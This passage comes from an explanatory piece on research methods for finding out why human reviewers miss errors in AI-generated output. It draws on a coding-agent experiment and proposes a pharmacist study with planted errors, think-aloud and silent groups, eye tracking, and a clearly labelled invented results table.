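The logs can't show everything participants considered. Someone who read the faulty line and thought it was fine could leave the same log as someone who never read it. The eye-tracking analysis didn't resolve this ambiguity, because it used general measures, such as how many times per minute people's eyes came to rest, which weren't a reliable sign of success.

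Pauses in typing were more informative. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. Thinking aloud would have been especially useful during these pauses, because the log is empty when people may be doing their best checking.

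The overall success rate is a poor guide to other tasks, since participants fixed one defect in only 8% of attempts and another in 75%. Most participants also rated their Python skills as intermediate. The seven who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners, but these groups are small.

Working developers report similar difficulties. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 201 developers, 51% of whom said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code written by AI agents. A developer who has missed many errors without finding out may not be among the 51%, because people can only report difficulties they are aware of.

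### Planting errors to find the weak spots

A developer could combine these methods to find out which errors pharmacists miss and why. The developer would start with 40 AI answers that a panel of experts has checked thoroughly, then make a second version of some, each with one error of a known type. The error might be a wrong dose, an invented reference, a missing warning, or a reply to a slightly different question. Copying errors that AI systems have really made would be best, because people may invent errors that are too easy to spot.

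Each pharmacist would see either the correct or the faulty version of each answer, chosen at random. The correct versions are needed because a pharmacist who rejected everything would catch every planted error. After each answer, she would give a verdict and rate her confidence, so the developer could separate errors that fooled her from errors she accepted with doubts.

Half the pharmacists would think aloud and the other half would work in silence. The developer would record everyone's screen and eye movements.

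The planted errors should be rare, or the pharmacists will start hunting for them. In the experiment with the coding agent, some tasks contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail. When a silent defect came right after one of these visible failures, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that suspicion fades this quickly. But one participant said that learning of a failure "made me think there might be a trap", which is a good reason not to tell pharmacists how they are doing until the end.

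When errors are rare, the study needs many pharmacists. Suppose each group has 20 pharmacists and each pharmacist sees one wrong dose. If 10 catch it in silence and 16 catch it while thinking aloud, the difference would be only borderline significant. The developer could recruit more pharmacists or concentrate on one or two types of error.

After the last answer, the researcher would review some of them with the pharmacist, including every planted error she missed. The review would also include some correct answers, so that being asked about an answer doesn't give away that it is wrong. For each one, the researcher would:

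1. Replay the screen and eye movements without sound, and ask what she remembers thinking.
2. Ask her to read the answer again and say whether she would change her verdict.
3. Ask a specific question, such as "Is the dose right for this patient?"
4. Point out the error, if there is one, and ask whether she agrees.

The step at which the expert finds the error suggests why she missed it. If rereading is enough, she was probably careless or in a hurry. If she needs the specific question, she had the knowledge but didn't think to use it, as seems to have happened with the NASA scientists and their citations. If she sees the problem only after the researcher explains it, or still disagrees, she may lack the knowledge, or the panel may be wrong.

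The researcher could have half the pharmacists reread the answer at step 3 instead, to separate the effect of the question from the effect of another reading. The NASA study lacked this comparison.

The replay has to come before the researcher points out the error, because people can invent memories and reasons to fit what they have just learned. If the pharmacist says during the replay that the dose looked high, she may well have noticed it and dismissed it. If she says "I did wonder about that" only after being told of the error, her remark is much weaker evidence. The remark would be more believable if the original recording showed some sign of doubt, such as her eyes returning to the dose several times.

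### When talking makes people harder to fool

The design includes a silent group because talking, like explaining, could prevent some of the mistakes the developer wants to study. A pharmacist who reads an answer aloud is less likely to skip the line with the dose, and putting a vague unease into words may turn it into a definite objection.

The extra time that talking takes may help too. Participants in the coding experiment averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. That doesn't prove that extra time helps, since finding and repairing a defect takes time.

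Suppose the developer runs the experiment with a large number of pharmacists and gets these results, which are invented:

| Planted error | Missed in silence | Missed while thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 50% | 20% |
| Invented reference | 90% | 88% |
| Reply to a slightly different question | 40% | 55% |

Pharmacists who work in silence miss half of the wrong doses, but the transcripts alone would make wrong doses look like a fairly minor problem. To explain those misses, the developer would have to rely on the silent group's eye movements and their comments in the review.

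The two groups miss about the same number of invented references, so the transcripts are probably a better guide here to what pharmacists do when they work silently. They might show that pharmacists hardly ever mention the references, or that they read them out and accept them because the journal sounds familiar. The two groups could still miss them for different reasons, but the eye movements provide a partial check. If both groups look at the references equally often and for about as long, there is less reason to think that talking has changed how they read.

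The last row shows the opposite effect, as Barkaoui's suggestion about reading essays aloud would predict. Here the transcripts would exaggerate how often annotators overlook this kind of error.

The errors that pharmacists catch while thinking aloud can also show the developer which step exposes a mistake. If several pharmacists say something like "five hundred, and her kidneys are ... no", that step is comparing the dose with the kidney results. The silent group's eye movements could show whether that group tends to skip the comparison. If it does, the developer could place the kidney results next to the dose, or ask pharmacists to read doses aloud when a mistake would be dangerous, and then test with new planted errors whether either change helps.
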